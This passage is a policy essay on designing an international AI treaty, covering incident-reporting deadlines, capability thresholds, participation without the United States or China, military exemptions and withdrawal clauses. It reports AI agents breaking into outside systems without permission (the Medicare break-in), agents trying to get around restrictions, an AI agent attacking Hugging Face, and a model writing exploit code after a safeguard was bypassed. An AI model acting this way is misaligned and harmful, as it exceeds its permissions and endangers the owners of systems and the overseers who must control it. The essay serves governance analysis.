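An AI treaty could combine a fixed list with a few questions, as the WHO does. The list would contain events that always require notice, such as a model entering outside systems without permission, the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a developer's failure to shut a model down. For other events, the authority would ask whether the event was serious, whether it was unusual, whether it could affect another country, and whether other developers' models might do the same. If two answers were yes, the authority would have to notify the international body and any state at particular risk. The Medicare break-in did little damage, but it was unusual and affected another country, so it would require notice even without the list.

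Near misses, where an agent tries and fails to get around a restriction, need a separate rule. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of agent runs, and if developers reported every failed attempt, a small authority would receive more reports than it could handle. Developers could report within 24 hours whenever an agent got past a security barrier, and summarise the failed attempts once a month.

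The deadline should be counted from when staff have reasonable grounds for suspicion. OpenAI attributed its delay over the Medicare break-in to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A half-page first report could state which model was involved, which systems were affected and whether the activity was continuing. A fuller report could follow after 72 hours and a final one after a month. The EU already uses these three stages in its NIS2 directive on the cybersecurity of essential services, which also requires authorities to inform any other member states affected by an incident.

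Even four days may be too long for a flaw that attackers can exploit immediately. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. His figures are a politician's summary and will not hold for every flaw, but they are a good reason to make developers warn the owner of an affected system at once, without waiting for their own government's permission.

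### Secrecy and protection for those who report

A warning can cause harm if it describes a flaw that nobody has fixed. The notice to other states should therefore cover which systems are at risk and how to protect them, while the technical details should go only to the system's owner and the software's maker.

Governments may also want secrecy to manage the news. On 18 September a Services Australia official wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the break-in "without mutual agreement", according to Information Age. Limiting secrecy to perhaps 30 days after the repair would give a government time to prepare without letting it hide an incident indefinitely.

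States will hesitate to report if they expect punishment. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. An AI treaty could forbid members from imposing sanctions merely because a state had sent a warning. Members could still act if the state then did nothing about the problem.

Companies also fear being penalized for what they report. In the United States, pilots who report an inadvertent mistake to a NASA scheme within ten days generally escape a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. Australia may also give companies some protection if they report on time. Such protection should not cover recklessness or false reports, or a developer could escape a penalty for months of carelessness by reporting quickly. Employees also need protection, and a way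 to reach the international body if their national authority ignores them. CSIS finds whistleblower protection in most of the frameworks it compares, though not in New York's law.

Like the WHO, the body should also have the right to act on unofficial information. When Hugging Face disclosed that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it, the body could have asked every host state to have its developers search their records and to send a first reply within 24 hours. If a state refused to answer, the body could share what it knew with the other states. Some rumours would waste engineers' time, so the body would need staff who could judge technical evidence before it sent out requests.

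### How the rules now in force compare

Existing rules for frontier developers are slower than this design and cover fewer events.

| | When the first report is due | Who receives it | Would it have covered the Medicare break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 law | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office | Probably not, because nobody was hurt |
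| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office | Doubtful, because the model was unreleased and the portal was in Australia |
| The treaty design above | 24 hours | The national authority and the affected organisation | Yes |

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice adds specific deadlines. New York's law sets a limit of 72 hours, as CSIS notes, but doesn't take effect until January 2027.

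If California's rule had covered the Medicare break-in, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to a California office that had no duty to tell the Australian government.

On 10 November, Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that this creates no duty yet and sets no start date. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). An Australian law could require foreign developers to report, but Australia would find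 it hard to investigate a developer in San Francisco without American help.

States may agree on reporting more easily than on tests or licences. In September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards. He would begin with comparable tests and cross-border incident reporting because countries do not trust one another enough for more, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

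### Calling a meeting before anything goes wrong

The Call for Control suggests an institution that could convene states as soon as a model crossed a capability threshold, before it had harmed anyone. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before there is any incident to report, and he proposes confidential notification to a regulator, according to Biometric Update.

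States would first have to agree on a threshold and how to measure it. OpenAI rates its own models as "High" or "Critical" for cyber abilities, while the American government's threshold is classified. A treaty might instead require a meeting when a model breaks into a defended test network in at least 10 of 20 attempts. By chance, a model that succeeds in 40 percent of attempts on average would reach 10 successes in about one in four tests, and a model that averages 60 percent would fall short in about one in eight. Evaluators should therefore repeat the test when the result is close.

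The developer would have to report the result before release, early enough for governments to act. If it gave 14 days' notice and the focal points met by secure video within three days, they would have at least 11 days left before release. The head of the body should be able to call the meeting without a vote, much as the WHO's director-general can declare an emergency after hearing from experts and the state concerned. If members had to vote, the host state could lobby against a meeting that might delay its developer's product. The incident channel between the United States and China could carry the first notice between those two governments.

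Governments would also need to agree in advance on what they might do after a warning, or they could lose a month, as they did in February 2020. They could arrange early access for people who defend hospitals and power grids, ask other developers whether their models were close to the same threshold, or ask the host state to use its legal power to delay the release.

If every new model above the threshold led to a meeting, officials would soon stop paying attention. The body could instead call a meeting only when the first model crosses the threshold, then set a higher one. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, making each threshold eight times the previous one would lead to about one meeting a year for that ability. Between meetings, focal points could use a lower-level alert to share uncertain test results without summoning ministers.

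## Can it work without the United States or China?

The United States and China dominate frontier AI, but a treaty may have to start without one or both of them. Epoch AI's figures put about three-quarters of AI supercomputing performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. If every other country joined, a treaty would cover about 25 percent of the total without the United States, 85 percent without China and 10 percent without either.

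The most capable models come from the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to a speech by the head of the White House science office, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026).

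### What other countries control

Countries other than the United States and China have a larger share of the chip supply chain than of computing power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and two South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory they need. In theory, these suppliers' governments could block exports to a state that supervised its AI developers badly.

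The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are unlikely to withhold chips or chipmaking machines from the United States, because ASML's machines contain American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure. The United States is also organising the suppliers through Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Brookings counts 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands.

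An AI treaty would need a workaround to include Taiwan, which is not a UN member and which China would object to admitting as a state. Taiwan endorsed Pax Silica's principles in a separate statement, and the World Trade Organization admitted it in 2002 as a "separate customs territory".

Countries with data centres can refuse building permits, inspect the sites and regulate the companies that run them, but they still need chips. On 16 November 2026 the US government announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in third countries, and it exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. Malaysia may therefore need American permission to equip data centres on its territory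 with these chips.

Other countries' best leverage is probably their customers. Kratsios said that more than three-quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms were outside the United States. Their governments can make safety tests a condition of sale, though a developer may choose not to sell there. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new image-handling model in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. A condition of sale also does not cover a model that a company trains and uses only internally.

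### What Washington rejects and what it signs

"We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios told the New Delhi summit in February 2026. He argued that bureaucracy and central control would hold back the technology, and that AI governance "must be local". He accepted that some rules are needed to earn public trust, but wanted them to cover particular uses and industries.

A treaty that left testing and licensing to each government would meet part of this objection. But it would still commit Congress to passing certain laws, and Kratsios also warned against international efforts that sacrifice "national self-determination". The administration is more open to non-binding texts. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, it joined 91 countries and organisations, including China, in signing the summit's declaration, a year after refusing to sign the one from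 Paris.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- They will monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
- An external auditor or evaluator will check it independently.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

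Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If Congress did that, the United States would have part of the domestic law that a treaty would require.

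The administration has been more willing to deal directly with China. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not restrict it to systems far beyond human ability.

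### China's organisation and its account of the talks

China says it supports global governance of AI under UN leadership, and has founded its own organisation. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. Xi presented WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", in the words of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

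Xinhua lists broad aims for WAICO, such as promoting cooperation and keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but they do not include testing models or reviewing how governments supervise developers. At an expert meeting in July that Brookings summarised, speakers noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. But WAICO has a headquarters, members and a powerful sponsor, so it could later train regulators or help its members apply a standard agreed elsewhere. Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, so countries don't have to choose between the two camps.

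Beijing described the September agreement differently from Washington. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Beijing later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). The name matters little, but officials who cannot agree on a name may also struggle to define the incidents that each side must report.

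### What followed in November

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, set out what he expected from the dialogue on 10 November. The two sides would share good practice in testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These are two of the subjects an AI treaty would cover.

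Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced the new chip rule. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

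The next day Bessent said the leaders had made a more specific agreement that humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". China's state news agency attributed a more general statement to Xi that did not mention the military. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both versions. What either government has promised will remain unclear until both publish the same text.

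Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither the US nor the Chinese government has an institution with both the skill to evaluate models and authority over national security. American evaluators could therefore agree on a test with their Chinese counterparts, and another agency could then stop them from sharing the results.

### When one host state switches off a model

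In June 2026, the United States showed how much power a host state has over users in other countries. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed both models under export controls. Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic said less capable rival models could do the same.

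TechCentral reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide overnight and restored access about two weeks later, after a negotiation that the company said had no rules or playbook. Customers in other countries lost the service because of a decision their governments had no part in. Brookings reports that many Pax Silica members then wanted assurances that they would keep access to American models.

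This is encouraging for a treaty in one respect, because a national authority in the United States could enforce an order to withdraw a model almost immediately, and the order would protect people in every country. But another government could not issue or reverse that order. It can bar a model from its own market, but it cannot make a foreign developer supply one.

This power disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Several leading Chinese developers release their models this way. The founder of one of them, Zhipu, argues that broad access makes AI more secure. But the Chinese government can control such a model only before its release, so other countries have more reason to want China to test its models well.

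### A standards body in Washington

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the securities industry pays for and the US government oversees. AI companies would fund the body, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats.

At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for up to 30 days of tests before release. The tests would cover cyber and biological dangers, deception, and dangerous actions that models take by themselves. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them to enter the US market, wherever its developer was based. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the plan, and had already argued in the Financial Times for a similar international forum led by the United States. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal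 agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

The Hassabis plan could start quickly because one government could set it up alone. It would also give companies a known procedure instead of a sudden order. But the US administration could still use its export powers outside that procedure. TechCentral also notes that the plan gives African governments no voice in decisions about models they depend on. An international forum might let other governments present their views, but Washington would still control the companies.

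The other gap is that a Chinese developer that did not need American customers could ignore the tests. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, also doubts that the voluntary stage would work. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," he said. The standards body would be more useful to the rest of the world as part of a treaty. It could do the testing for the American authority, and the US government would answer to other treaty members for the quality of the body's work.

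### Four ways to bring states in

Drafters can write a treaty so that it takes effect only after the most important states have joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China are among those that have not, so it is still not in force 30 years later.

A treaty can be more flexible if it takes effect under a formula instead of requiring named states to join. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36 percent, refused to ratify, so the protocol depended on Russia, with about 17 percent. It took effect in 2005 after Russia joined. An AI treaty that required states with 55 percent of computing power could never take effect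 without the United States. To start without either the United States or China, it would have to require 10 percent or less.

The United States and China could instead start alone and invite others later, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft proposes. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and more than 100 countries eventually joined them. France and China refused. France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980. Starting with the United States and China would immediately cover about 90 percent of computing power. But the two governments might excuse each other's violations, and later members would have to accept rules they had no part in writing.

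A group of willing states could start soonest, perhaps with governments that signed the Paris declaration. It could agree on test methods, train evaluators, share warnings and set common conditions for selling models, but it could not inspect a training run in California.

The last option is a universal treaty that offers exemptions to win over reluctant states. The Paris Agreement on climate change has 194 parties, largely because each sets its own targets. Finke notes that only 57 had submitted their new targets by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. An AI treaty that let every government choose its own tests might attract as many members but have as little effect.

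| Approach | Share of computing power covered at the start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for key states | None until they join, then at least 90% | One state can prevent it from starting |
| American-Chinese core | About 90% | The two can protect each other |
| Club of willing states | At most 10% without both powers, or 85% with the United States | It cannot supervise developers in states that stay out |
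| Universal treaty with exemptions | Nearly all, apart from what states exempt | Duties may be too weak to matter |

These approaches can be combined. A club could start with duties that are easy for its members to accept, such as reporting incidents and undergoing reviews. Harder duties, such as holding back a finished model, could take effect only once both the United States and China had ratified. Members would then not have to restrain their own companies while American and Chinese companies faced no such limits, and the body would already have staff and working methods when the two countries joined.

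### Military exemptions and reservations

Neither the United States nor China is likely to let foreigners review its military AI. According to Brookings, a memorandum that Trump signed in June 2026 orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. His administration is unlikely to accept limits from an international body if it won't accept them from its own suppliers.

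The wording of a military exemption matters because armed forces often use the same models as businesses. If the treaty exempted any model with a military customer, a government could free a developer from testing a model by signing a small military contract for it. A narrower clause would exempt only military uses of a model. The developer would still have to test any model that it also sold to civilians, and a purely military model would need testing before it moved to civilian use.

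Warnings should cover military models too, since an escaped model is just as dangerous to a foreign hospital whoever trained it. The nuclear accident convention offers a compromise. It does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would report them voluntarily.

A state can also try to change its obligations by making a reservation, a statement on joining that it does not accept part of the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states may generally make reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they defeat its purpose. The Montreal Protocol forbids all reservations. An AI treaty could forbid reservations to the duties to test models and accept reviews, but allow them on lesser matters.

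A country can attach its own conditions even when it joins a ban. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, the Senate required that no sample collected on American territory be sent to a foreign laboratory for analysis. The Senate would probably make a similar demand about model weights, and an AI body could accept it because its reviewers would not need copies.

### How to leave

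Governments are more likely to join a treaty they can leave. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention generally bars withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. A state can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving, but only under strict conditions. Finke thinks members of an AI treaty might meet those conditions if a country outside the treaty were about to overtake them.

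The table gives the notice that six earlier treaties require, and Finke's paper discusses all of them.

| Treaty | Notice required | Who has left? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years, after a first term of about 14 years | Japan gave notice, which ended the treaty |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | North Korea, though many members do not recognise its withdrawal |
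| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | The United States, in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 12 months | Nobody |

Withdrawal does the most damage when a treaty has few members. The missile treaty ended when the United States left, because Russia was the only other party. The Paris Agreement survived both American withdrawals. A body that began with only the United States and China would be as fragile as the missile treaty until other states joined.

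Finke considers a treaty between China and the members of NATO that would cap the computing power used to train AI. Over the treaty's five-year term, a new organisation would work out when members could safely raise the cap, taking account of the risks of AI systems escaping control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. Members would have to approve the organisation's conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

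Finke would also let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before they lost their lead. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

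A notice period of four months looks short for the states that remain. At the speed assumed earlier, a departing state with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP 29 days after its notice expired. The other members would have about five months to prepare for the resulting model, and much less if the state trained it secretly during the notice period. They should be able to stop selling chips to a departing state as soon as it gives notice.

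The five-year limit has a similar weakness. A government that wanted the cap to end could refuse every condition and extension. Finke also warns that developers who expected the cap to end would spend the final months preparing to expand. The problem is less serious for a treaty that requires testing but does not cap training, because members could update the tests and thresholds without an end date.

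### Would a body without both powers be empty?

According to Finke, 95 states have signed the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, but none of them has nuclear weapons. Its supporters hope it will make these weapons less acceptable, but it does not legally bind the countries that have them. An AI treaty without the United States and China could likewise end up with many members and almost no frontier developers.

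The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is evidence that an international body can work without China, which joined only in 2007, 18 years after the FATF began. The FATF has grown from 16 members in 1989 to about 40, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed themselves to its standards. But the United States was a founder, and other countries had good reason to follow rules that affected their access to American banks. Wheeler argues that the FATF succeeded because breaking its rules carried real penalties.

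The FATF's history is therefore better evidence for a club without China than for one without the United States. If a club without China held back an American model with a dangerous ability, a Chinese developer might release a similar model about seven months later, assuming the gap between the two countries stayed the same. Hospitals and power companies could use that time to repair their systems. But if the Chinese developer published the model's weights, the club could not withdraw the model.

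A club without the United States would have to rely on its members' buying power. That would give it more leverage than the nuclear ban treaty has, since the nuclear powers do not need to sell their weapons to the treaty's members. The club could make American and Chinese developers test the models they sold in its markets, and it could warn its members when something went wrong. It could not make either government supervise training, or find out about a model that a developer never sold abroad.
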